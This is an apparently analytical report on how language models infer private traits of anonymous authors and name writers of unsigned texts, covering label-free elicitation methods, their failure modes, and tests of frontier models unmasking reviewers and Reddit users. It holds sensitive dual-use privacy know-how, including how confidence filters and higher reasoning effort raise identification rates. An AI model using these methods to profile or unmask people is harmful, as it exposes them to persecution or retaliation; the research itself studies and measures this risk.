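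Only the point about Llama applies to the blogs, and it is a general one. The three tasks in the first argument don't include gender, where the plain prompt scored 65% in their own test and 75% in the later one. Even a low score with a plain prompt wouldn't rule out memory, because elicitation is meant to find what plain prompts miss.

Still, memory is unlikely to explain most of the result. A model that remembered the labels well should score much higher than 80%. The 2006 classifier, trained only on blogs, also reached about 80%, so the posts clearly carry the information. The best evidence comes from the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected. These private conversations could hardly have been in a public training set, yet Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the model in the blog tests, inferred gender from them better than a trained classifier did. Repeating the blog test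 with posts written after the model's training ended would check this directly.

### What the pairs give away

Every pair in the gender test has one post by a man and one by a woman, so whoever built the pairs had to know the authors' genders. The methods are never given each author's gender, but they rely on exactly one claim in each opposed pair being true.

If men and women are equally common, the genders of two unknown authors can form four equally likely combinations, which take 2 bits to specify. Knowing that the genders differ leaves two combinations, or 1 bit. The test's designers therefore gave the label-free methods half of the information in the labels.

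An outsider with a folder of anonymous posts can't build such pairs. If the outsider pairs posts at random on a forum with equal numbers of men and women, half of the pairs will have two authors of the same gender, and for those pairs the question of which author is the man has no right answer. On a forum that is 90% male, only 18% of the pairs would be mixed. The consistency rule would still make the method label one author in each pair as the man, so it would label many men as women. The results above don't show how accurate ICM or bootstrapping would be on randomly paired posts or on single posts.

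The misconceptions test has a worse version of the same problem. Shrivastava and colleagues found that its consistency rule came from the correct answers. One question is about the biggest European city that is not home to a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. All of these are wrong, so the rule forces the model to give them the same label. If the model correctly labels one of them false, it gets the others right too. Some of ICM's 91% on that test may therefore come from the labels. The surveys that Mahbub and colleagues used have less of this problem, because anyone can see that "yes" and "no" are opposite answers without knowing which one most Brazilians gave.

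Labels for gender are easy to get, because anyone can download the blog corpus. Putting some of its labelled posts into a prompt worked about as well as any other method in both studies. A label-free method would be most useful for traits that few people state in public, such as an illness or a sexual orientation, but these experiments didn't test any such trait. Those traits would also be harder to infer without labels. They are often rare, and Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that label-free methods can fail when one answer is much more common than the other, or when something else in the text is more salient to the model than the trait.

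## What a few labels add, and when label-free methods fail

Bootstrapping and ICM have mostly succeeded on data where no pattern in the text was more prominent than the one the researchers wanted, the two possible answers were about equally common, and every question had a right answer. Shrivastava and colleagues call these conditions idealized. Someone who sorts anonymous authors by a private trait can't count on any of these conditions, and without labels may never find out that one of them didn't hold.

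### Poems about the sun

Salience is how prominent a concept is to the model compared with other patterns in the same data. To show that ICM depends on salience, Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as the better one. They instructed the Llama 70B base model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

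Llama can presumably tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but nothing would lead it to connect the word with quality. Labels based on rhyme or imagery would be just as consistent with one another. The researchers deliberately left the rule out of the instructions, whereas someone looking for women among anonymous bloggers would state that aim in the prompt. But later experiments suggest that naming the concept is often not enough.

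### Bananas, sheds and Alice

CCS, which trains a probe to give opposite answers to opposite statements, has a more basic problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of a text can reach the lowest possible loss. Suppose a probe meant to detect women authors detects mentions of football instead. For a post that mentions football, it gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0, and it does the reverse for every other post. The two probabilities always add to 1 and are never near 0.5, so the loss is zero, just as it would be for a perfect gender probe.

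The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that CCS will find them. To test what CCS does find, the researchers used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On DeepMind's Chinchilla model, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. Two standard ways of finding patterns in unlabelled data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, also picked up the added word.

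Because real posts don't end in "Banana", the next prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion of a film rather than the reviewer's. The researchers note a simpler possible explanation, that the probes only detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

That explanation doesn't fit another experiment, in which Alice gave no opinion on the text in question. Earlier examples in the prompt showed that she identified topics correctly except when a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given when a text was about a company. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so someone who trained a single probe could have got either result by chance. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers.

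Forum posts often include other people's opinions. If the Alice results carry over, a method meant to find the writer's religion could instead find the religion of an uncle the writer is arguing with.

Wen and colleagues say that ICM deals with this problem because its labels must be both consistent and predictable from one another. But a model could easily predict "Banana" labels from other "Banana" labels, so requiring predictability doesn't by itself exclude them.

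### The stress tests of 2026

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on data that broke each of the three conditions. All the methods used Llama 3.1 base models to score how likely a claim was to be true:

- **Prompting:** a plain prompt, examples with random labels, and bootstrapping.
- **Label-free probes:** CCS, PCA and probes with random weights.
- **Easy-to-hard probes:** trained with labels, but only on a much easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger.
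- **Combinations:** CCS mixed with easy-to-hard training, and weighted votes of 128 or 256 probes.

The researchers used golden labels to show what was achievable. They used bootstrapping as a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute, and they left out methods that fine-tune the model. They gave the label-free probes an advantage by using the correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

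**Competing features.** The 8-billion-parameter Llama had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to one solution, chosen at random. Adding a professor's agreement with that solution to the prompt lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks changed most results by less than five points, and a different grammatical tense by less than two. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient feature to the model.

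LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each with a label for factual accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched leaning better for every method except the votes of PCA probes. The other methods would therefore tend to group a true left-wing claim about wages with a false one, even though the prompt asked for them to be separated.

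A lack of knowledge may explain part of this. A small model is unlikely to have the facts to check a state senator's claim about a road budget, but it can easily identify which party would like it. Whatever the cause, the effect on anyone relying on the answers is the same.

For a third dataset, Civil Comments, the prompt asked which reader comments from news sites were sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping had failed on LIAR, where the PCA votes worked, so without labels nobody could have known which method to trust on which dataset.

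The political leaning in LIAR belonged to the statement, not to its author, who might be quoting an opponent or disagreeing with their own party for once. The result therefore doesn't show that models can easily sort people by their politics. Leaning is also bound to stand out in a collection of political claims, whereas a post about cooking may not have any. The result does suggest a risk for less prominent traits. If a set of posts differs in politics, a label-free method looking for the writers' religion might sort them by politics instead. Politics may also be one of the easier traits to infer from political writing without labels, but the experiment didn't test that on authors.

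**Unbalanced data.** Label-free methods learn from unlabelled examples, and whoever collects them may not know how many of each kind there are. The researchers used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They measured how often a method scored a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, no method exceeded 75% except the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't learn from these examples. That probe reached 87% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 67% on the smaller one.

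Imbalance did not always hurt. On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did as well or better when they learned only from wrong solutions, but clearly worse when they learned only from correct ones. The researchers had not expected the first result, so it is hard to predict how imbalance will affect a new trait.

**Questions without an answer.** The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. The researchers measured this as:

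relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores ÷ variance of all the scores

If every solution scores +1 or −1 and every opinion scores 0, the result is 100%. If the opinions also score +1 or −1, in equal numbers, it is 50%. All the label-free and easy-to-hard methods stayed below 60%, even those that judged the mathematics well, so they scored opinions about as confidently as mathematics. In a summary of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Other methods had only learned to tell mathematics from politics, partly because the mixture was so unusual.

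### Applying the conditions to authors

None of these experiments sorted authors by a private trait, and there seems to be no published test of doing so without labels when the trait is rare or hidden. What follows is therefore reasoning, with the nearest evidence given for each case.

Gender comes closest to meeting the conditions. Male and female are both common answers, most people fit one of them, and the blog tests suggest the difference is salient to the model. But those tests used pairs with exactly one man, which guaranteed a balance that a real forum wouldn't have.

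A rare illness is a much harder case. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) gives the typical definition of a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000, which means at most about five in a random group of 10,000 authors. Suppose a plain prompt correctly classifies 90% of the people with the disease and 90% of those without it. It would flag about 1,000 people, only four or five of them correctly. If bootstrapping then takes four of the flagged posts as its examples of ill authors, there is a 98% chance that all four authors are healthy, and the next round would learn from those mistakes. Using only the most confident guesses could help, but only if the ill authors mention something as telling as an insulin pump is for diabetes.

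Models can notice such clues. In the assistants' messages that Huang and colleagues studied, the clues included carbohydrate counts, which suggested diabetes, and requests to leave out garlic and onion, which suggested irritable bowel syndrome. But the test counted only correct guesses of the secret, so it does not show how many healthy people the guessing model would have called ill.

Sexual orientation and immigration status raise a different problem, because a person's posts often don't give enough evidence to determine them. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), a model analyzed a phone whose contacts included immigration lawyers and concluded that the owner "or someone close to you" had dealt with immigration issues. The qualification was sensible, since the owner might be a citizen helping a spouse get a visa. A method that must label each author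 "immigrant" or "not immigrant" couldn't record that uncertainty.

Scores also fall sharply when the text contains no trace of the information, and better elicitation can't fix that. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on invented profiles, and their average score for gender was 18.5 out of 100 from text alone but 92.9 with pictures. For income, which people rarely disclose, every model scored below 6.

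Panda and colleagues came closest to directly testing what models do when a text doesn't reveal an author's traits. They had many models describe who had written neutral questions. Caution about one trait did not carry over to others. Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed race or gender but assigned a level of education to over 95% of the writers. Telling the models to abstain when they lacked evidence reduced the guessing substantially. These were plain prompts to chat models, though, and a label-free method can't abstain unless its designer adds that option.

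### What labels are for

Even a small number of labels can fix several of these problems. They show which of two groups is which, and whether the groups reflect the intended trait at all. They allow someone to measure accuracy and to choose a confidence level below which the method should not answer. The numbers here assume a method that is right about 80% of authors and a trait that half of them have:

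| Purpose | Authors with known traits |
|---|---|
| Tell which group is which | 9, for a 98% chance of getting it right |
| Check that the groups reflect the trait | About 20. The method should get 16 right, which guessing would do less than 1% of the time |
| Measure accuracy to within about 8 points | About 100 |
| Check a confidence cut-off | About 30 above the cut-off. If 27 are right, the true share is probably between 74% and 98% |

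Labels help most with salience when they include cases that separate the intended trait from other features the method is likely to detect instead. With labels for twenty women who write about relationships and twenty men who write about cars, a researcher can't tell whether a method detects gender or topic, but adding a few women who write about cars makes it possible to tell.

Researchers can also use labels to mark questions that a method should not answer. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on the mixed mathematics and politics data, labelling every opinion halfway between true and false, and the probe handled both kinds of question well.

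Labeling takes much more work when a trait is rare. Finding 20 people with a disease that affects 1 in 2,000 means checking about 40,000 random authors. It is quicker to collect labels from people who state the trait openly, for instance in a patients' forum. This resembles easy-to-hard training and has the same weakness, because people who announce an illness may write about it quite differently from people who hide it.

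### How many labels make a difference

Examples in a prompt can help even when their labels are wrong, because they show the model what form the answer should take. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this effect separately from the value of correct labels. One example with a random label came within a point of the best result with correct labels when the model judged which of two chatbot answers was more helpful. On the mathematics solutions, random labels raised accuracy to about 61%, and correct labels raised it to about 68% with sixteen examples. Random labels did harm for gender, so correct labels, or at least the model's own guesses, matter more there than for some other tasks.

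Large numbers of labels can improve performance beyond what elicitation achieves, as the ten-point gain on mathematics problems and chatbot answers suggested. Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models to judge chatbot answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku did 15.2% better when trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM than on 512 pairs labelled by people, and Claude 4 Sonnet did 6% better. But when people labelled all 5,000 pairs, Claude 4 Sonnet did better on average with the human labels.

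One labeled writing sample per person can be enough to name the author in most cases. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a method based on Llama 3 70B that picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time in a one-shot setting. Another method identified who wrote a piece of computer code about two-thirds of the time among hundreds of candidates, using a single sample from each candidate. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) found that adding samples of the candidates' writing to the prompt generally raised accuracy, but the best result was only 43.3%. The tests with and without samples also used different sets of authors.

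Labels for traits are harder to get than usernames, and there is less evidence about them. In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026), GPT-4.1 did poorly at rating the writer's personality from short German messages, and fine-tuning clearly improved small models' ratings. The models were scored against human readers' ratings, so the study measured agreement with those readers rather than accuracy about the writers' actual personalities.

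### Learning from poor labels

Someone without reliable labels might use unreliable ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on labels made by much weaker models. They measured how much of the distance to golden labels this covered:

share of gap recovered = (accuracy with weak labels − accuracy of the weak model) ÷ (accuracy with golden labels − accuracy of the weak model)

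If a weak labeller is right 60% of the time, and a strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the weak ones, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%. In nearly every setting, the strong models did better than the models that had labelled their data. On 22 standard language tasks, with the weakest labeller and the strongest model, the typical recovery was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when training also reinforced the strong model's own confident predictions. For judging chatbot answers, recovery was only about 10%.

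The strong model may learn the weak model's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the strong model should not train for too long. In the OpenAI experiments, accuracy often rose and then fell during training. Stopping at the peak helped, but finding it required ground-truth labels.

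Labeling mistakes are probably easiest for a model to copy when they follow a simple rule. For example, someone could label every author who writes "my husband" a woman and every author who writes "my wife" a man. These labels take little effort to produce and are mostly right, but they are wrong about every author in a same-sex marriage. A model trained on them for long enough may learn to detect the phrase rather than infer the author's gender.

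### Is an adversary who cannot check harmless?

A label-free method that finds the wrong pattern still produces a full set of consistent and confident labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage, because people most need these methods where they have no labels to test them with. They write about supervising AI systems, but the warning also applies to lists of people.

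Being unable to check their results limits some adversaries. A blackmailer needs the secret to be real and would waste most threats on people who don't have it. Others can act without being right. A government that punishes homosexuality might run a label-free method on men's forum posts, and the method might sort the men by their interest in theatre. Gay men who write only about football would then be safer than they would be with a method that worked, while straight men who like theatre would be in more danger than if the errors were random. Running the method again would probably flag the same men, which could look like confirmation.

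A second method might not expose the mistake either. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracy would explain, although they work on different principles. The men on the list would struggle to clear themselves, since no record proves a person's orientation. A few dozen reliable labels could reveal that the list was really about theatre, but officials have little reason to collect them if they don't mind punishing the wrong people.

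## Naming the author of a single text

In open-ended attribution, a user pastes one unsigned text into a language model and asks who wrote it, with no list of candidates, no samples of anyone's writing and no web search. Older methods such as Delta can't do this because they need known texts to compare with the anonymous one. A language model was trained on much of the public web, and may have learned how particular people write and what they write about.

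### Kelsey Piper's drafts

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper described testing it on her unpublished writing. It named her from 125 words of a draft about the Ukrainian television comedy *Servant of the People*, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other well-known bloggers instead. Opus 4.7 also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her.

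Other writers soon tried the same thing. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) reports that a model recognised the columnist Megan McArdle from 1,441 words of an old romance novel and 1,132 words of a science fiction novel, both unpublished. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers succeeded with part of a 2019 book. However, the model's training data may have included that book. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) used two new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject on which Stevens had published almost nothing.

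Opus 4.7 also failed to identify some authors, including friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names. *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* reports that the model couldn't identify Mills from a full blog post, even though Mills had kept the blog for over ten years and the post accidentally included its title. Stevens's own success rate fell from about 90% to about 15% within a day, for no clear reason. When *claude knows who you are* was discussed on the forum LessWrong, some people repeated the result and others couldn't. One commenter pointed out that if a thousand people try this and ten succeed, those ten will announce that anonymity is over and the other 990 won't report their results.

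The successes show that the ability exists, because picking the right name out of millions several times in a row is very unlikely to be luck. But they can't show how common it is, and Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* calls them "anecdata".

A self-test also covers only the texts of the person who runs it. Mills suspects that the model recognises a subculture's style and names its best-known writer. When Piper gave the model a friend's messages from a group chat, it named Piper and another member of the group. If 200 people wrote alike and a model attributed all their texts to the most famous one, that person's self-test would succeed every time. But if all 200 wrote equally often, only one in 200 of the model's answers would be right. Properly measuring how well a model identifies authors requires texts by many writers, including obscure ones.

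### From matching to naming

Two years earlier, *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) was still testing models on a much easier task. It gave them one text and a pile of others, all unnamed, and asked which of the others had the same author. With 50 machine-learning papers by five authors, GPT-4 Turbo's first choice was right 70% of the time, compared with 18% for random guessing. This fell to 53% when the model was told to ignore the topic and look at style. These figures are rough because they come from only ten groups of authors.

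The researchers also built pairs of newspaper articles in which topic would mislead the model. Half the pairs were by one writer on two subjects, and half were by two writers on the same subject. GPT-4 Turbo recognised only about half of the pairs by the same writer, and when it judged that a pair had the same writer, it was right 74% of the time.

In *AIDBench*, the prompt always included the right answer. Without candidates, a model has to produce the name from what it learned in training. Desai and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hicke and Mimno and by Adewumi and colleagues, who found that language models could name famous authors from text alone but struggled with less popular ones.

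### The secret reviews

Desai and colleagues ran the first large test of open-ended attribution on recent models in November 2026. They used 18,677 texts, most of them peer reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Reviewers for such conferences stay anonymous so that they can criticise colleagues' work freely.

The ICML collection has 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people, and neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public. Hal Daumé, one of the paper's authors, had access as the conference's programme co-chair, and a university ethics board approved the study. Daumé alone handled the reviews and ran the experiments on them. The model providers received only the text of each review, under terms that bar them from training on it. Daumé scored the answers locally, and the team published only totals.

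A second private set had 398 reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files. The other four sets were public texts that appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The team removed bylines and other direct clues, then asked each model for a name, its reasons and its confidence. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
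|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,136 ICML reviews | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| 398 contributed reviews | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,559 public journal reviews | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| 120 papers on language processing | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| 206 stories | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,258 Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Fable 5.2 used one review and no list of candidates, whereas Narayanan and colleagues' program, which picked the right blog 20% of the time, used several posts and a list.

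An AI detector classed about half of the public journal reviews as AI-written, and the models hardly ever named the person responsible for those. Excluding them raises Fable 5.2's score on journal reviews from 21% to 39%. The papers were easier than they look because naming any one co-author counted as correct. The scoring for the ICML reviews accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. When names had to match exactly, Fable 5.2 scored 50.1%.

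The 55% also applies to an unusual group, machine-learning researchers, who publish a great deal of the kind of technical prose that AI companies train their models on. The Reddit comments had at least 200 words each and came from 32 communities, most of them technical or academic. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 79% of comments in a forum on the C++ programming language but only 13% in one on anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may collect more text from programming forums to make their models better at coding.

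A correct answer on Reddit was a username, which readers of the original comment could already see. Inferring the username would matter when someone posts the same kind of comment from a second account they want to keep separate, or pastes it somewhere without any name. Identifying the person behind the username takes another step.

### Had the models seen the answers?

A model trained on a text that appeared next to its author's name could repeat the name without inferring it. This can't explain the ICML result, because no public page linked those reviews to their writers. The four public sets also rule it out for Opus 5.5, since every text in them appeared after that model's release. Fable 5.2 came out in November, about ten days after the team finished collecting the texts. Its main training data ended in June, but later stages of training can include newer text, so the private ICML reviews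 are the safer evidence for that model.

The models had very probably been trained on other writing by the same people, and could not have named anyone otherwise. That exposure is therefore the likely cause of the ability rather than a flaw in the test.

Information about the user is a more serious problem for the self-tests. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. The team therefore ran the main experiments through the API, which doesn't add such details. The comparison of reasoning effort described below still used Claude Code, because the team thought the account holder's identity was unlikely to matter for strangers' Reddit comments.

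People who tested themselves in a chat window had less protection against the model using information outside the text. One participant in the LessWrong discussion found that a private "incognito" chat still gave the model the user's approximate location. When a reader of Piper's article tried the test, the model first named writers listed in the reader's saved preferences, and it named Piper only after the reader deleted the list. Piper had anticipated this problem and got the same result through the API, as did a friend on another computer.

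### Familiarity

The best predictor of whether a model can name a writer is the model's familiarity with the writer's name. Desai and colleagues gave models only a name or username, asked them twice to rate their familiarity with that person from 0 to 3, and averaged the two ratings. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0. Opus 5.5 identified the writer for 40 of the 71 stories by people it rated at least 1.5 and for only one of the other 135 stories.

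A model's familiarity with an author predicted identification better than the author's prominence did. For ICML reviewers, the numbers of papers and citations hardly predicted Fable 5.2's success (correlations of 0.13 and 0.11). How often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of training text was a better predictor (0.31). On Reddit, between an account that Opus 5.5 could identify and one it could not, the model's familiarity rating was higher for the identifiable account 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the number of posts.

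People who post a lot are much easier to name. Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 2% of comments by people who had not posted in the same community during the previous year, 13% of those by people with 1 to 50 posts, and 69% of those by people with more than 500. Very active users also wrote more of the comments, so the model's overall accuracy on Reddit falls from 31% to 24% if every user counts equally. Among fiction writers, the model named 4% of those without a profile on the book site Goodreads and all of those whose books had more than 10,000 ratings there.

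One model's rating also predicts another model's success, probably because both were trained on much the same web pages. Someone trying to unmask a stranger can't use the rating until they have a name to ask about, but an author can use it to roughly estimate their own exposure.

### Length, citations and topic

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified the author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. A model may need far less text to identify a familiar writer, as Piper's 125 words show.

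Reviewers who cite their own papers often give themselves away. In 106 of the public journal reviews, the reviewer did this, and Fable 5.2 named 80% of those reviewers, compared with 17% of the rest. These 106 reviews were 7% of the total but accounted for about a quarter of its correct answers. The team could not check the ICML reviews for the same effect because its ethics approval didn't cover further experiments on them. An unknown part of the 55% may therefore come from reviewers who cited themselves.

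A model might also work out who is likely to write about a subject without recognising anything in the text. To test this, the team gave Opus 5.5 only the topic and asked who works on it, or, for a journal review, who might have reviewed the paper:

| What Opus 5.5 was given | Correct |
|---|---|
| Five keywords about a paper | 12% |
| The paper's title and abstract | 53% |
| The paper's full text | 76% |
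| Title and abstract of a paper under review | 2% |
| The review itself | 28% |

A paper's subject reveals a lot about who wrote it, partly because a research field may have only a few active groups and partly because the authors wrote the abstract themselves. The subject alone is nearly useless for identifying a reviewer, since hundreds of people might be qualified to review the same paper.

But the test doesn't show that the rest is style, because a full review also contains the reviewer's opinions, technical knowledge and favourite references. In a public review for *Nature Sustainability*, one reviewer self-described as "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and took a specialist position on whether economic growth makes people happier. Fable 5.2 combined those clues with the British spelling and slightly non-native grammar, and named the reviewer correctly. Carrigan, in *Ask an LLM*, had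 seen something similar with the older Opus 4.5, which pointed to a citation of the sociologist Margaret Archer and to her terminology in an unpublished draft.

The models' explanations are weak evidence of how they reached a name. Piper called some of them "absolute nonsense", such as a claim that followers of effective altruism are known to love the film she had reviewed. Desai and colleagues had Gemini use web search to check factual claims from the explanations four models gave for ICML reviews. Gemini found support for 96% of the claims it could assess, but a model may have added true facts about a researcher after choosing the name.

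Stevens's jiu-jitsu paragraphs are better evidence that style can identify an author, because their subject did not point to Stevens, but they are only one case. When the team had an AI rewrite texts to disguise their style, accuracy fell but stayed well above zero, so style and content probably both help identify the author.

### Is the ability latent?

Whether the ability to name authors is latent depends on how well the model knows the author.

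For familiar writers, there is little left to elicit. The main experiments used a long prompt that asked for a list of observations with quotations. On 500 public reviews and 500 Reddit comments, the team also tried simply asking Fable 5.2 who had written the text. The samples contained more than the usual share of familiar writers:

| | Names given | Correct names |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, simple question | 294 | 128 |
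| Reviews, long prompt | 442 | 134 |
| Reddit, simple question | 296 | 157 |
| Reddit, long prompt | 480 | 181 |

The long prompt raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on reviews and five on Reddit. It mostly made the model guess more often. For reviews, 44% of the names the model gave in response to the simple question were right, compared with 30% for the long prompt, so the simple question may get more trustworthy answers.

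Extra reasoning makes a large difference for writers whom the model half knows. Recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, and the user can choose how much effort they spend. The team tested this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, grouped by the model's own familiarity rating. Fable 5.2 got these percentages right:

| Familiarity with the account | Low effort | High effort (the default) | Maximum effort |
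|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| A little familiar | 8 | 18 | 38 |
| Moderately familiar | 70 | 71 | 85 |
| Very familiar | 88 | 90 | 89 |

For accounts that were a little familiar, accuracy is about 20 percentage points higher at maximum effort than at the default. That group is small. Among the 19 accounts with results at both the lowest and highest effort, accuracy rises from 8.4% to 44.2%. Desai and colleagues compare this with factual questions, where reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than well-known ones. Raising the effort is also easy, since it requires no labels or training, only more computing time per answer.

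Prompting helps little with unfamiliar accounts, because a prompt can't supply writing that the model never learned. At maximum effort, the model identified 8% of them, possibly because it had learned more about a few of those people than its ratings indicated.

Opus 5.5 also seems to store something like a profile of the writers it can recognize. Given only a username and the name of a community, it wrote two comments in that person's style. It had already rated 166 of the accounts familiar and identified them from real comments. For 74 of these, a separate run of Opus 5.5 named the person from at least one of the two imitations. It named no one from the imitations of the 149 accounts that Opus 5.5 had neither rated familiar nor identified. No human readers judged the imitations, so they might not fool anyone who knows the person.

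For naming an author, a newer model matters more than a better prompt, whereas for inferring traits, the AutoProfiler method made more difference than switching from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Opus 4.6 attributed Piper's film review to somebody else, but Opus 4.7 correctly named Piper. Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit commenters as Opus 5.5, which was less than two months older. Fable 5.2 ran at a higher effort setting, but raising Opus 5.5 from medium to high effort barely changed its results. Developers can therefore find most of the risk to well-known writers with a simple test, but they have to repeat it for every new model and run it at maximum effort to find the risk to lesser-known writers.

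### Confidence as a filter

Someone who wants to unmask authors doesn't have to believe every answer. Of the answers that Fable 5.2 gave at 25% confidence or more, 87% were right, as described earlier. For every 1,000 recent public texts, its answers divide like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | 250 | 217 | 33 |
| Less than 25% | 750 | 53 | 697 |

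Ignoring the low-confidence answers removes 95% of the wrong names, so the overall accuracy of 27% understates the danger to people the model can identify. Only 0.3% of all answers from Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence.

The same cut-off works much less well for other models. Answers at 25% confidence or more were right 76% of the time for Opus 5.5 and about half the time for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated that much confidence in 72% of its answers, and only 7% of those were right. It was the only open-weight model of the five in the naming tests, so people who run a model on their own computers, where no provider can monitor them, had by far the least reliable one.

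Asking a model the same question again is not a good substitute for a confidence score. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was right every time for 25% of them and wrong every time for 63%. Its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, without the large swings that Stevens saw in a chat window.

The 87% also depends on who wrote the texts. Suppose an employer runs 1,000 anonymous complaints through Fable 5.2, and only a tenth as many as before are by people the model can recognise. If the model makes confident mistakes at the same rate as before, about 22 of the names it gives with at least 25% confidence will be right and 33 will be wrong. An employer who accused all of those people would be wrong about three in five of them.

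## Linking accounts and tracing people through the web

A model can name a writer from memory only if it learned about that writer in training, and it has learned little or nothing about most people. Somebody who wants to unmask an anonymous poster, such as a night nurse with an allotment, can instead collect clues from the posts and look for a person who fits them all, even if no single clue identifies the author.

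### How weak traits become an identity

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 census figures to estimate that about 87% of Americans had a combination of five-digit postcode, sex and date of birth that nobody else shared. The figure was 53% with town in place of postcode, and 18% with county. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, recalculated the 87% figure from the 2000 census and got 63%.

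Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It had 54,805 voters in five postcodes. Five postcodes, two sexes and about 36,500 possible birth dates make 365,000 combinations. If each combination were equally likely, about 86% of voters would share theirs with no one else on the list. Hospital records that states shared or sold often included postcode, sex and birth date but no names, so anyone with both lists could match names to diagnoses.

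To identify someone from a unique combination of facts, a searcher also needs a list that links those facts to a name. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a later test by Sweeney on volunteers who had shared their DNA without their names. About 579 had given all three facts, and Sweeney could name 241, or 42%, from voter rolls and other public records. About 97% of the names were right.

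In their retrospective *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) point out that 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person in the world. A trait that one person in a hundred has gives 6.6 bits, so five such traits would be enough if they were independent. But traits usually overlap. Someone who works on a hospital ward is much more likely than most people to work nights, so also knowing that they work nights adds less information than it would alone.

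### The Netflix match

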